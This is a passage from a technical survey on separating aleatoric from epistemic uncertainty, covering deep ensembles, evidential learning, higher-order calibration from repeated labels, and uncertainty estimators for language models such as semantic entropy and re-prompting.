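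Ensembles of five ordinary networks had the best average rank for separation on all three datasets. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this is because each network starts from different random weights and is trained separately. Dropout and similar methods take all their predictions from a single training run. How well these methods detected unfamiliar images also depended on how the researchers modelled AU, which should not happen if EU is separate from AU.

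In every combination with an epistemic uncertainty (EU) component, average EU was less than one-fifth of aleatoric uncertainty (AU). The gap was larger for ordinary networks than for generative ones, yet ensembles of ordinary networks separated the two best. So a very small EU can still rank images usefully, although it adds almost nothing to total uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues multiplied EU by a constant before adding it to AU, but this did not help.

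### What a correlation can prove

Baur and colleagues write that EU and AU "should be uncorrelated" if the entropy formulas work. De Jong and colleagues argue that this is wrong whenever the true uncertainties are correlated, because valid estimates must then be correlated too. But they go too far in calling a high correlation a sign of a well-calibrated model. If the true rank correlation is 0.4, perfect estimates will have the same rank correlation, so a value of 0.9 means that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

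Wizgall and colleagues could measure the true correlation because they generated the outcomes themselves. Across their regression tasks, the rank correlation between the noise and the variance of the plausible functions averaged 0.42. Deep ensembles' estimates had a correlation of 0.36, and all but one of the listed methods were within 0.15 of the true value. The exception, a method based on decision trees, had a correlation of 1.00. The excess was larger when they also counted the network's own error as part of EU. The datasets were small tables of measurements, so these results don't overturn those from ImageNet. But they show that a moderate correlation may come entirely from the data.

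A low correlation proves even less, since two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. *HybridFlow* (2025) nevertheless treats correlations closer to zero as a sign of greater disentanglement. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 for a system that tracks objects in video and concludes that this confirms disentanglement. It has some better evidence for AU, which was higher where the system made larger errors. For EU, it cites a drop in the estimate as models got larger, but Fellaji and Pennerath saw the same pattern and considered it a defect.

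*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found rank correlations between AU and EU as high as 0.91, which fell when the researchers removed the cases with the highest TU. They took the fall as a sign that the models had learned to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But TU is the sum of AU and EU, so removing its highest values cuts off the range over which the two rise together. Removing the cases with the highest sums would normally also lower the correlation between two noisy copies of the same number.

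### Annotators' disagreement as a measure of noise

Many of these tests treat disagreement between human annotators as the true AU. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) points out that human labels reflect people's total uncertainty, which includes their ignorance. That ignorance is probably small for photographs of cars and aeroplanes, but two doctors may disagree about a medical scan because one has seen more cases of a rare disease.

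Annotators' habits also cause disagreement. A radiologist who always draws tumours slightly too large will disagree with colleagues even when the tumour's edge is clear. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) therefore models each annotator's bias and variability separately from what the image alone implies.

People and networks may not have the same information. Christensen and colleagues used three-dimensional lung scans, but their networks received only small, flat slices. A shadow that is ambiguous in one slice may be obvious to a radiologist who can see the slices above and below. Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the recorded inputs, so its true value for the network can be high even where the radiologists agree.

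Labels from only a few annotators also give a rough measure of entropy. Suppose each of four annotators independently has a 90% chance of seeing a tumour in a scan. The entropy of one annotator's label is 0.47 bits, but about 66% of the time all four will agree and the measured entropy will be zero.

These errors weaken the estimate that unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45. The best AU estimates had a correlation of only about 0.46 with the same human labels, so EU estimates tracked the supposed noise almost as well as AU estimates did. If annotators' disagreement correlates at only 0.6 with the real noise, and the errors are independent, an observed correlation of 0.45 implies a true one of 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. But if noise leaked into the EU estimates, 0.45 would be too high. The figure is therefore a rough guide rather than a strict limit.

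The strongest recent claim of separation also relies on annotators. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first predicts concepts from a text, such as the quality of the food and service in a restaurant review, and then uses them to predict a label, such as the overall sentiment. Five components predict each concept, and the range of their predictions forms a credal set. The variance of those predictions is the EU estimate. The researchers train a separate component directly on annotators' responses to estimate AU.

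On restaurant reviews, this estimate of aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.785 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.287 with the system's errors. Removing the aleatoric component lowered the correlation with annotators' uncertainty to 0.356 but hardly changed the epistemic result. Training the component without annotators' responses lowered the correlation with their uncertainty to 0.523.

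Most of this advantage therefore comes from training AU on the kind of response that the test uses. That is a sensible way to predict what annotators will say, but it doesn't establish that AU is unaffected by the system's ignorance, because the researchers did not vary the amount of training data. They measured annotators' uncertainty as the share who answered "unknown", so a concept that everyone marked as unknown would score highest even though nobody disagreed. AU about the concepts also differs from AU about the final label. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, when EU was low, the system predicted overall sentiment more accurately for reviews with high AU than for those with low AU (85.7% compared with 78.8%). For example, a review consisting only of "Disappointing." contains no information about the food, but its overall sentiment is clear.

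### The formula, the posterior and the data

Using a different formula for epistemic uncertainty can change the result, even with the same networks. In de Jong and colleagues' ImageNet ensemble, mutual information had almost no correlation with label noise, but another measure of epistemic uncertainty, the average divergence between pairs of networks, had a correlation of 0.69.

The entropy formulas can also fail de Jong and colleagues' conditions when the posterior is exact, so a better approximation to the posterior would not always prevent the failure. For example, when a learner starts with a uniform belief about a coin's bias, the AU estimate changes as it sees more tosses, although the coin's real noise stays the same.

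The formula for EU does better in this example because it hardly responds to how noisy the coin appears. After 20 tosses, mutual information is 0.032 bits if half were heads and 0.028 bits if all were heads. But the epistemic variance in linear regression grows in proportion to the noise variance, even with an exact posterior, so we shouldn't expect every measure of EU to stay constant when noise increases.

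*Not Just How Much, But Where* tests an approximation to mutual information that gives each class a share of the epistemic uncertainty. The share is the variance of the class's probability divided by twice its mean. If two networks give a tumour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each class contributes 0.16/(2 × 0.5), or 0.16 nats. The total is 0.32 nats, and the exact mutual information is 0.37. When the researchers trained a whole Bayesian network from scratch, this total responded less to added label noise than mutual information did. When they used a pretrained network, both measures got much worse. They conclude that the quality of the approximate posterior matters at least as much as the choice of measure.

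Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, also blame small ensembles and methods that don't sample from the true posterior. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. De Jong and colleagues note that Mucsányi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, and for nearly every method the correlations there were at least as high as on ImageNet.

Part of the explanation is that neither AU nor EU can exceed TU. If a network gives one class a probability of 99% and another 1%, TU is 0.08 bits, so both parts must be small. AU and EU are therefore both low for photographs that are easy to recognise, and both can be high for difficult ones. This correlation can exist even when EU passes the label-noise test. Suppose AU and EU are 0.1 and 0.02 bits for an easy photograph, and 1 and 0.2 bits for a difficult one. If shuffling labels adds 0.3 bits to both AU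 values and doesn't change EU, EU passes the test, but AU and EU still rank the photographs in the same order.

The two kinds of test are therefore useful for different purposes. Someone checking whether a larger training set has reduced a network's epistemic uncertainty can use an EU estimate that passes the test on dataset averages. A hospital deciding whether a scan is blurred and should be repeated, or is unfamiliar and should go to a specialist, needs estimates that separate for each image.

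## Measuring the split from repeated answers to the same question

Most training sets give one label for each input, which cannot show how much of a forecast's uncertainty is noise. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues illustrate this in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose the model gives a 50% forecast for a large group of scans that it can't tell apart. Every scan in the group might be ambiguous, with a 50% chance of a cast, in which case all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or half of the scans might clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not, in which case all of it is epistemic.

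If each scan appears once, with one label, both groups produce the same data: a random sequence in which about half of the labels are positive. No test, training method or larger sample can then tell the two groups apart. Single labels can sometimes prove that part of the uncertainty is epistemic, as when someone finds a feature that separates scans with a 90% chance of a positive label from scans with a 10% chance. But failing to find such a feature doesn't prove that the remaining uncertainty is noise. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) note in *Experts Don't Cheat* that researchers can put a lower bound on this kind of error but have trouble finding an upper bound.

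A coin can be tossed repeatedly to estimate its probability of heads. For other data, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that learners usually assume similar inputs have similar probabilities. This treats outcomes from similar inputs as tosses of one coin, so the accuracy of the resulting split depends on how well the assumption holds.

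### Training a network to report its own ignorance

Evidential deep learning tries to learn both kinds of uncertainty from data with only one label per input. A single network outputs a second-order distribution, usually a Beta distribution for two classes or a Dirichlet for more, and is trained to minimise a loss on those labels. Gillis and Trappenberg date the first such methods to 2018. They take little compute because they need only one network and one forward pass.

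Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that the usual losses reward the wrong answer. Many methods take an ordinary loss and average it over the second-order distribution. If that distribution has mean m and variance v, the average squared error on an outcome y is

(y − m)² + v.

The variance only adds to the loss, so v = 0 always minimizes it. After seven heads in ten tosses, a network trained this way would estimate the coin's chance of heads at 70%, with no uncertainty about that estimate.

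Designers therefore add a penalty for confidence, often λ times the divergence of the second-order distribution from a uniform one. Suppose half of a coin's tosses land heads and the loss is squared error. The best second-order distribution is then roughly normal, with a standard deviation of √(λ/2), which is 0.07 for λ = 0.01. A Bayesian who started with a uniform belief would have about the same standard deviation after 50 tosses. The network's would be 0.07 after ten tosses and after ten million, because the loss includes the penalty once for every toss. Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that a large λ keeps the learner uncertain even with unlimited data, while a small one makes it certain from the start. Their theorems don't rule out a suitable value in between, but no value of λ is suitable in this example.

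Their simulation gives a more favorable picture of the method than the theorem does. With λ = 10 and a fair coin, the entropy of the second-order distribution fell from 9.96 bits after ten tosses to 4.87 bits after 100,000. These values match a penalty applied once to the whole dataset rather than once per toss. With a single penalty, the distribution keeps narrowing as the number of tosses grows, but λ still determines its width at any given sample size.

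Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any other loss could make it best for a learner to report its actual beliefs. No loss can make the honest report the only best one. Suppose one learner is sure that a coin is fair, and another thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both expect heads half the time, so both expect the same loss from any given second-order distribution they might report. The same reports are therefore best for both, although their beliefs about the coin are different.

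The 2023 preprint makes the stronger claim that, under its conditions, an honest report cannot minimise any loss, even tied with other reports. This is too strong. Squared error on the mean of the reported distribution meets the first set of conditions, and an honest report minimises it, as does every other report with the same mean.

Evidential networks may still be useful detectors, but these results cast doubt on the size of the uncertainty they report. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to regression and counts. Some methods apply the loss to the average forecast instead of averaging the loss. Many second-order distributions then fit equally well, since a narrow and a wide Beta distribution can both have a mean of 50%. When the researchers trained such a network 40 times on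 the same 1,000 examples, the estimated parameters varied widely between runs. Adding a penalty made them more stable, but the penalty works like an "uncertainty budget" that the designer sets for the training data. None of the penalties they tried made the networks' uncertainty match the variation they measured by retraining on newly drawn training sets.

Jürgens and colleagues conclude that only comparisons between inputs can be meaningful. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) build on earlier findings that the EU of evidential methods does not vanish even with infinite data. They likewise say the methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. But in a 2026 benchmark on ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found that two evidential methods were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images,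 and were worse than a single ordinary network at choosing which images to leave unclassified.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute the failure to a mismatch in the data: a second-order distribution describes probabilities, but training compares it with labels. They argue that probabilities cannot be observed even in principle, because each input has one fixed probability. Probabilities do vary across a group of inputs, however, and repeated labels for each input give some information about how much.

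### What a second label adds

Suppose two doctors independently judge each of 1,000 scans that the model can't tell apart. They both say yes to 400 scans, both say no to 400, and disagree about 200. The two groups from the start of the section would give different counts.

| Group of 1,000 scans | Both yes | Both no | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan has a 50% chance of a yes | 250 | 250 | 500 |
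| Half are certain yes, half certain no | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| The example | 400 | 400 | 200 |

Let p be the probability that a doctor says yes to a particular scan, and m the average of p over the group. Because the two answers are independent once the scan is fixed,

share of both yes = average of p²,

share of mixed = average of 2p(1 − p).

The variance of a single answer to a given scan is p(1 − p), so the noise is half the mixed share. The covariance between the two answers is the share of both yes minus m², which equals the variance of p across the group. In the example, m is 0.5 and

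total variance = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

noise = 0.2 / 2 = 0.10,

ignorance = 0.4 − 0.5² = 0.15.

This is the law of total variance again, with the true probabilities in place of the candidate models' predictions. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error on either part is about 0.012.

The calculation depends on the doctors answering independently. If every scan had a true 50% chance of a yes, but the second doctor copied the first in 60% of cases, the expected counts would also be 400, 400 and 200. All the uncertainty would be noise, but the calculation would still attribute 0.15 to ignorance.

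Pairs of answers determine how the variance splits, but not how the entropy splits. The counts fit a group in which 30% of scans always get a yes, 30% always get a no, and 40% get either answer with equal probability. The average entropy in that group is 0.40 bits. The counts also fit a group in which half of the scans have a probability of about 0.89 of getting a yes and half have a probability of about 0.11, which gives an average entropy of 0.51 bits. Adding a third doctor would not distinguish the two groups, because both would still give the same counts. Four doctors would distinguish them, since all four would say yes to 32.5% of scans in the first group and 31.0% in the second.

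### Predicting pairs

Johnson and colleagues build this calculation into training. They call a model second-order calibrated if its forecasts are calibrated (they match how often outcomes occur) and it correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary and covary among inputs it treats alike. They prove that this is equivalent to making calibrated forecasts of pairs of labels. Training can therefore use the ordinary logarithmic loss on pairs, without anyone observing a true probability.

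The model forecasts the first label, and then forecasts the second after seeing the first. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. In the doctors' example, seeing one yes raises the forecast of a second from 0.5 to 0.8, much as one failed component was evidence that others would fail. The variance due to ignorance is

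0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15.

If the pair forecasts are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. It also gives a margin of error. For a group with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of inputs have a true probability within 0.1 of the forecast. For the doctors' scans, with a variance of 0.15, the same formula gives a margin of 1.7, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

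A second guarantee limits how often the model gives an answer that could never be right. Johnson and colleagues call the ratio of the two forecasts, 0.5/0.8 or 0.625, the model's confidence. If the model answers yes for every scan in the group, at most 1 − 0.625, or 37.5%, of those scans can have a zero probability of a yes. The share would be exactly 37.5% if those scans had no chance of a yes and the rest had an 80% chance.

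They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. The goal was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The pair-trained network received two random labels per photograph together, and the other methods received the same labels as separate examples, so any advantage came from the pairing. In a harder version, they scrambled the middle of each image and added extra classes. The table shows each method's predicted and actual squared error, both summed over classes.

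| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two pair-trained networks | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its members disagreed no more than before. The pair-trained network detected the increase because its estimate includes errors that an ensemble's members would share. Its estimate was less reliable for individual photographs. The networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty for them.

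The same idea works for sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a digit is even or how to spell it. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, it gave the sentence "That's an even number" a probability of only 2.5%, partly because it could have phrased its answer in many other ways. When that sentence was supplied as a first answer, the probability of the model repeating it was 4.8%. The ratio of the first probability to the second, which serves as the model's confidence, is 0.53, close to the chance that a random digit is even. For a sentence spelling out "seven", the ratio was 0.09. Across many samples, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the predicted limit. But some malformed sentences had a confidence above 10,000, although a calibrated model's confidence can never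 exceed 1.

### Matching the whole distribution

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from two labels to any number. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs for which it outputs the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Such a model should put all its weight on 50% for the ambiguous X-rays, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the mixture of clear cases.

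Under this condition, the model's AU term in the entropy identity equals the average true entropy of the inputs in the group, and its EU term equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the group's average. The result requires no assumption about how the world generates the data or whether the candidate models include the truth. It also applies to ensembles and Bayesian networks, so researchers can use it to check any method that outputs a second-order distribution.

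With k labels per input, Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker version that approaches the full one as k grows. Two labels per input are enough if noise is measured as 4p(1 − p), the variance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under their general bound, estimating this within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 pairs per group. The bound is very conservative, since the doctors' 1,000 pairs already give a margin of about 0.05 on the same scale. Measuring noise as entropy takes more labels per input, for the reason the two groups of scans illustrated.

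Their simplest procedure leaves the original classifier unchanged:

1. Sort inputs into groups according to the classifier's forecasts.
2. Collect k independent labels for each of a sample of inputs in every group.
3. Turn each input's labels into shares, such as 70% yes and 30% no.
4. Use the list of shares from a group as the second-order distribution for every input in it.

Small values of k make inputs look less noisy than they are. With two doctors, the procedure would treat the 800 scans on which they agree as certain and the other 200 as evenly split. Its estimate of the average entropy would be 0.2 bits, but the true value is at least 0.4 bits in both groups described above.

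An experiment on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, shows the effect. Ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph, and their labels had an average entropy of 0.6 nats. With one label per photograph, the average error in estimated AU was 0.615 nats, about the same as estimating zero AU for every photograph. The error fell to 0.349 with two labels, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the researchers also used ten labels per photograph as the truth.

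On CIFAR-10H, the error fell from 0.307 with two labels to 0.026 with fifty, compared with 0.308 for an ensemble. The ranking is plausible, but the sizes of the errors are hard to interpret. The paper gives the average true AU of these photographs as 0.17, so by its own definition of the error, reporting zero for every photograph would have produced a lower error than either the ensemble or the two-label version.

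### Where repeated labels fall short

Many outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, where several doctors can judge the same scan but the patient's bone has only one chance to heal. A second opinion therefore measures how much doctors vary, which may differ from how uncertain the outcome is. Repeated labels are easier to get from crowds of annotators, or when a small model learns to imitate a large one that can answer the same question many times. Even then, a fixed budget forces a choice between a second label for an old input and a first label for a new one. Ahdritz and colleagues leave that trade-off open.

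Labellers may also share information that the model never receives. Johnson and colleagues trained a model to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake and always know which patch of ice is unsafe. The model's input showed the patch only half the time, but both routes in each training pair avoided it. When the patch was hidden, the model's low confidence in shortcuts over the ice led the system to choose the safe way round. That decision is right, and it follows from classing the uncertainty as ignorance. Yet no amount of training could reveal a patch that the input doesn't show. For a fixed set of inputs, the uncertainty is noise, so the method measures ignorance relative to what the labellers know.

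The guarantees also apply to averages over groups. In the group where 600 scans are clear and 400 are even, the method assigns every scan a noise variance of 0.10, although the true value is zero for the clear scans and 0.25 for the even ones. A hospital couldn't use this number to decide which scans to repeat. A model that ignored the scans and gave every patient the same forecast could satisfy the definition perfectly, as long as it reported how much the true probabilities varied. Only a model that separates the clear scans from the even ones can give more specific estimates for each, and pairs of answers can show that such a model is possible without showing how to build it.

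Finally, the pairs describe only the population they came from. If the 1,000 scans came from adults and the hospital starts to treat children, a 50% forecast may cover a different mixture of clear and ambiguous cases. The measured 0.10 and 0.15 would then no longer apply, and the hospital would need new pairs to measure the new values.

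## Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge in language models

When a language model answers the same question a hundred times, all the answers come from one model, unlike the judgements of independent experts. Their variety therefore shows how the model spreads its probability, not how often each answer is right. Questions in ordinary language also complicate the split between aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU), because their wording may allow several answers and because a model can ask what the user meant or look up facts it lacks.

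*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a model may be uncertain. The question may have several right answers, leave out context that the answer depends on, or have one right answer that the model doesn't know.

| Question | Why answers may vary | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War | Royalists and Parliamentarians are both right | Give either answer |
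| Who is the president of this country? | The user has not named the country | Ask which country |
| Where in England was Judi Dench born? | The model does not know that the answer is Yorkshire | Look it up or decline |

Researchers usually class the first case as aleatoric and the third as epistemic. Many also class the second as aleatoric because no amount of training would reveal which country a user has in mind, although the user could remove the uncertainty with a one-word reply.

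### Grouping answers by meaning

When a model words the same answer in different ways, its answers look more varied than they are. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, a four-step calculation, to correct for this.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Use another language model to judge which answers mean the same thing, and put those in one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
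4. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

Suppose four answers out of ten are "Yorkshire", four are "She was born in Yorkshire" and two are "Lancashire". Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.52 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives 80% for Yorkshire and 20% for Lancashire, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits.

Grouping also works for computer programs, which mean the same thing if they behave identically on every input. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) sampled five programs for each of a set of easy programming problems. With an older OpenAI model, their version of semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests that the top program passed, compared with 0.17 for the probability the model gave to that program. However, their formula adds the logarithms without weighting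 them by probability, so it isn't an entropy. In one example, a group with a probability of 99.95% and two tiny groups get a score of 7.4, although the entropy is below 0.01 bits. The result is therefore better evidence for grouping programs by behaviour than for semantic entropy.

Semantic entropy can't distinguish the three cases. It is 1 bit whether the model splits its answers evenly between two factions, two presidents or two counties. It measures total uncertainty about the meaning of the answer, so separating the cases requires more information.

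### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, get this information by changing the question. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US". The method adds each one to the question, samples answers and averages the results. The entropy of the average then splits into two terms:

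total = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification.

This is the usual entropy identity with clarifications in place of candidate models, but the labels are swapped. The mutual information now represents AU, because it measures how much the answer depends on what the user meant, and the average entropy represents EU.

If the country is equally likely to be the US or France and the model knows both presidents, it is certain of the answer to each clarified question, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the average entropy is zero. The question about Judi Dench's birthplace needs no clarification, so its whole bit of uncertainty is counted in the average entropy. The same is true of the Civil War question, even if the model knows both factions. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the average entropy can be read as EU only if ambiguity in the input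 is the only source of AU.

They tested the ambiguity term with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked the ambiguous questions. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, a random ambiguous question scored higher than a random clear one 72% of the time. The figure was 55% for semantic entropy and 54% for an ensemble that varied the worked examples in the prompt, both little better than chance. With the dataset's own clarifications, the new method reached 90%, which suggests that the hard part is thinking of the right clarifications. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia article or two. On a second dataset, with deliberately obvious ambiguities in the instructions, the model's own clarifications were enough to reach 81%.

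These results support the ambiguity term but provide little evidence about the epistemic term, because the researchers used total uncertainty to predict wrong answers and did not test the epistemic term separately.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed asking a model the same question again with an earlier answer in the prompt. As Sharma and David explain, the method estimates epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between successive answers. The earlier answer should not change the response of a model that has the relevant knowledge, but a model without that knowledge may repeat it.

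Suppose a model first answers Yorkshire or Lancashire with equal probability, then repeats that answer 90% of the time when it is included in the prompt. The mutual information between the two answers is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. If including "Royalists" in the prompt doesn't affect which faction the model names next, the mutual information for the Civil War question is zero.

For the presidential question, however, an earlier answer that names the French president also suggests that the user meant France, so the model may repeat that answer. The table shows the scores in bits, assuming that the model splits evenly at first and that the earlier answer settles which country is meant.

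| Question | Semantic entropy | Ambiguity term from clarifying | EU from re-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil War faction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| President of this country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judi Dench's birthplace | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |

Clarifying alone can't distinguish the first case from the third, and re-prompting alone may confuse the second with the third. In this idealised example, using both would separate all three.

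Real models may not react to earlier answers in this way. Johnson and colleagues' pair-trained models also use a first answer to predict a second, but they learn from real pairs how much the first should affect the prediction. Re-prompting relies on how an ordinary model already responds to earlier answers. With "Royalists" in its prompt, such a model might name the other faction because it tends to avoid repetition. If it always switched, the mutual information would be 1 bit, and the method would attribute all of the model's uncertainty to missing knowledge even though the model had learned both answers.

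In Sharma and David's test on easy programming problems, the re-prompting score had a correlation of only −0.22 with correctness, compared with −0.56 for the score based on grouping. They suggest that this is because the problems were unambiguous, so there was little AU to remove. Their calculation may also be at fault, since a worked example gives a mutual information of 2.18 nats for three groups of answers, when the maximum is 1.10.

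### Questions with several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tests re-prompting and six other estimators on questions with several right answers. It defines aleatoric uncertainty (AU) as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. If only one answer is right, AU is zero and EU depends only on how much probability the model gives to that answer.

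When a question has only one right answer, a spread-out prediction must have high epistemic uncertainty (EU). If a model splits evenly between two answers, the right one has a probability of 50%, whichever it is, so EU is 1 bit. A confident prediction does not guarantee low EU. If the model gives one answer 99%, EU is 0.01 bits if that answer is right and 6.6 bits if it is wrong. But if EU averages 0.1 bits over many such questions, the model can be wrong on only about 1.3% of them. Entropy is therefore a useful sign of ignorance when questions have one right answer and the model is usually accurate.

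Neither guarantee holds when several answers may be right. If a model splits its prediction evenly between two answers, its epistemic uncertainty is zero if the answers are equally likely and 1 bit if only one is right. The prediction is the same in both cases, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be calculated from that prediction alone. Clarifying the question and re-prompting the model use additional predictions, so this proof does not rule them out.

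Tomov and colleagues measured the true distribution by counting how often Wikipedia supports each right answer. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, "Elsa" had 188 mentions and "Anna" 91, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions in a dataset they call MAQA* and 2,553 in another, AmbigQA*. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer. They tested three model families with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in two versions. The scores measure how often an estimator correctly ranks two questions by EU, and guessing would score 0.5.

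| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Re-prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information was the most consistent score on TriviaQA but performed at chance on MAQA*. Re-prompting did no better than semantic entropy, although it is designed for questions with several answers. The scores also performed worse as the true answers became more evenly spread. For the most ambiguous questions, many estimators ranked epistemic uncertainty in the wrong order, because a model could match the true answers only by spreading out its own.

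How serious this problem is depends on whether matching Wikipedia's frequencies is a good test of knowledge. A model that gave Elsa and Anna 50% each would have an epistemic uncertainty (EU) of 0.09 bits. A model that had learned both answers but gave "Elsa" 99% of the time would have an EU of 1.27 bits, even though both answers are right. Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in other collections of text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

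Goloburda and colleagues instead counted any valid answer as correct. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions, one for each reason for uncertainty, and tested 16 estimators on five models. A score of 1 means that declining the most uncertain questions first removes wrong answers in the best possible order, and 0 means that it does no better than declining at random. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several. The models' own stated confidence scored 0.61 and 0.26. The estimates were therefore much worse at catching mistakes when questions had several right answers, but still better than declining at random.

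The decline occurs because entropy can be high even when all the likely answers are acceptable. If the model gives each of eight equally good answers a probability of 1/8, the entropy is 3 bits.

Missing context had the opposite effect. The models mostly chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than when they got a clear question wrong. They almost never asked for clarification. Ambiguous questions can produce varied answers, but consistent answers do not show that a question was clear. None of the five models tested was a reasoning model, and the newest was GPT-4.1, so current systems may behave differently.

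Grünefeld and colleagues estimate EU without sampling, by measuring how much small changes to a model's weights would change the probability of its answer. They then add a simple estimate of AU. The combination predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where plausible answers conflict, but was near chance on TriviaQA. TriviaQA consists of plain factual questions, where missing knowledge should be the main cause of error and several other estimators do well.

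### Guessing is a choice

A system may estimate its own ignorance well and still not act on that estimate. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often leading models guess instead of declining when they can't answer a factual question correctly. In its October and November 2026 tests, the rates ranged from 4% to 59%.

These rates describe behaviour, which also depends on what training rewarded. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is 1%. If a wrong answer loses four points, guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above 80%. Two models with identical estimates of their chance of being right could therefore have very different guessing rates. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero even if it could not distinguish the questions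 it could answer correctly from the ones it could not.

### When the model can ask

In *Position*, a 2025 paper on language-model agents, Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci argue that follow-up questions make AU and EU harder to tell apart. If the model has to answer the question about the president immediately, its 1 bit of uncertainty is irreducible, however much it has learned about politics. That bit becomes reducible if the model can ask which country the user means, and irreducible again if the model decides to stop asking. Uncertainty that looks like missing knowledge may also turn out to be irreducible if the model searches for the answer and finds nothing that settles it.

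Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the follow-up leaves the set of possible inputs unchanged, because that set already includes every text. Only the model's position in the set changes as the conversation grows. This answers the possible objection that the change in the split is unsurprising because the follow-up adds an input feature, like the launch speed of a coin.

But this doesn't show that AU has turned into EU at any fixed point in the conversation. Given only the user's first message, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, and this remains true after the user replies. The reply creates a new forecasting problem with less uncertainty. The contradiction arises because "irreducible" usually means that more training would not help, while a chatbot can also reduce uncertainty in other ways. As with Young's acquisition classes, what is reducible depends on which actions are available.

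Looking things up blurs the distinction further. A model can learn Judi Dench's birthplace from a web page, just as it can learn from the user which country they meant. In both cases, more text in the conversation removes the uncertainty without changing the model's weights. For a chatbot, the practical difference is where it can get the missing information. A search engine can't reveal which country the user meant, and most users who ask where an actor was born don't know the answer.

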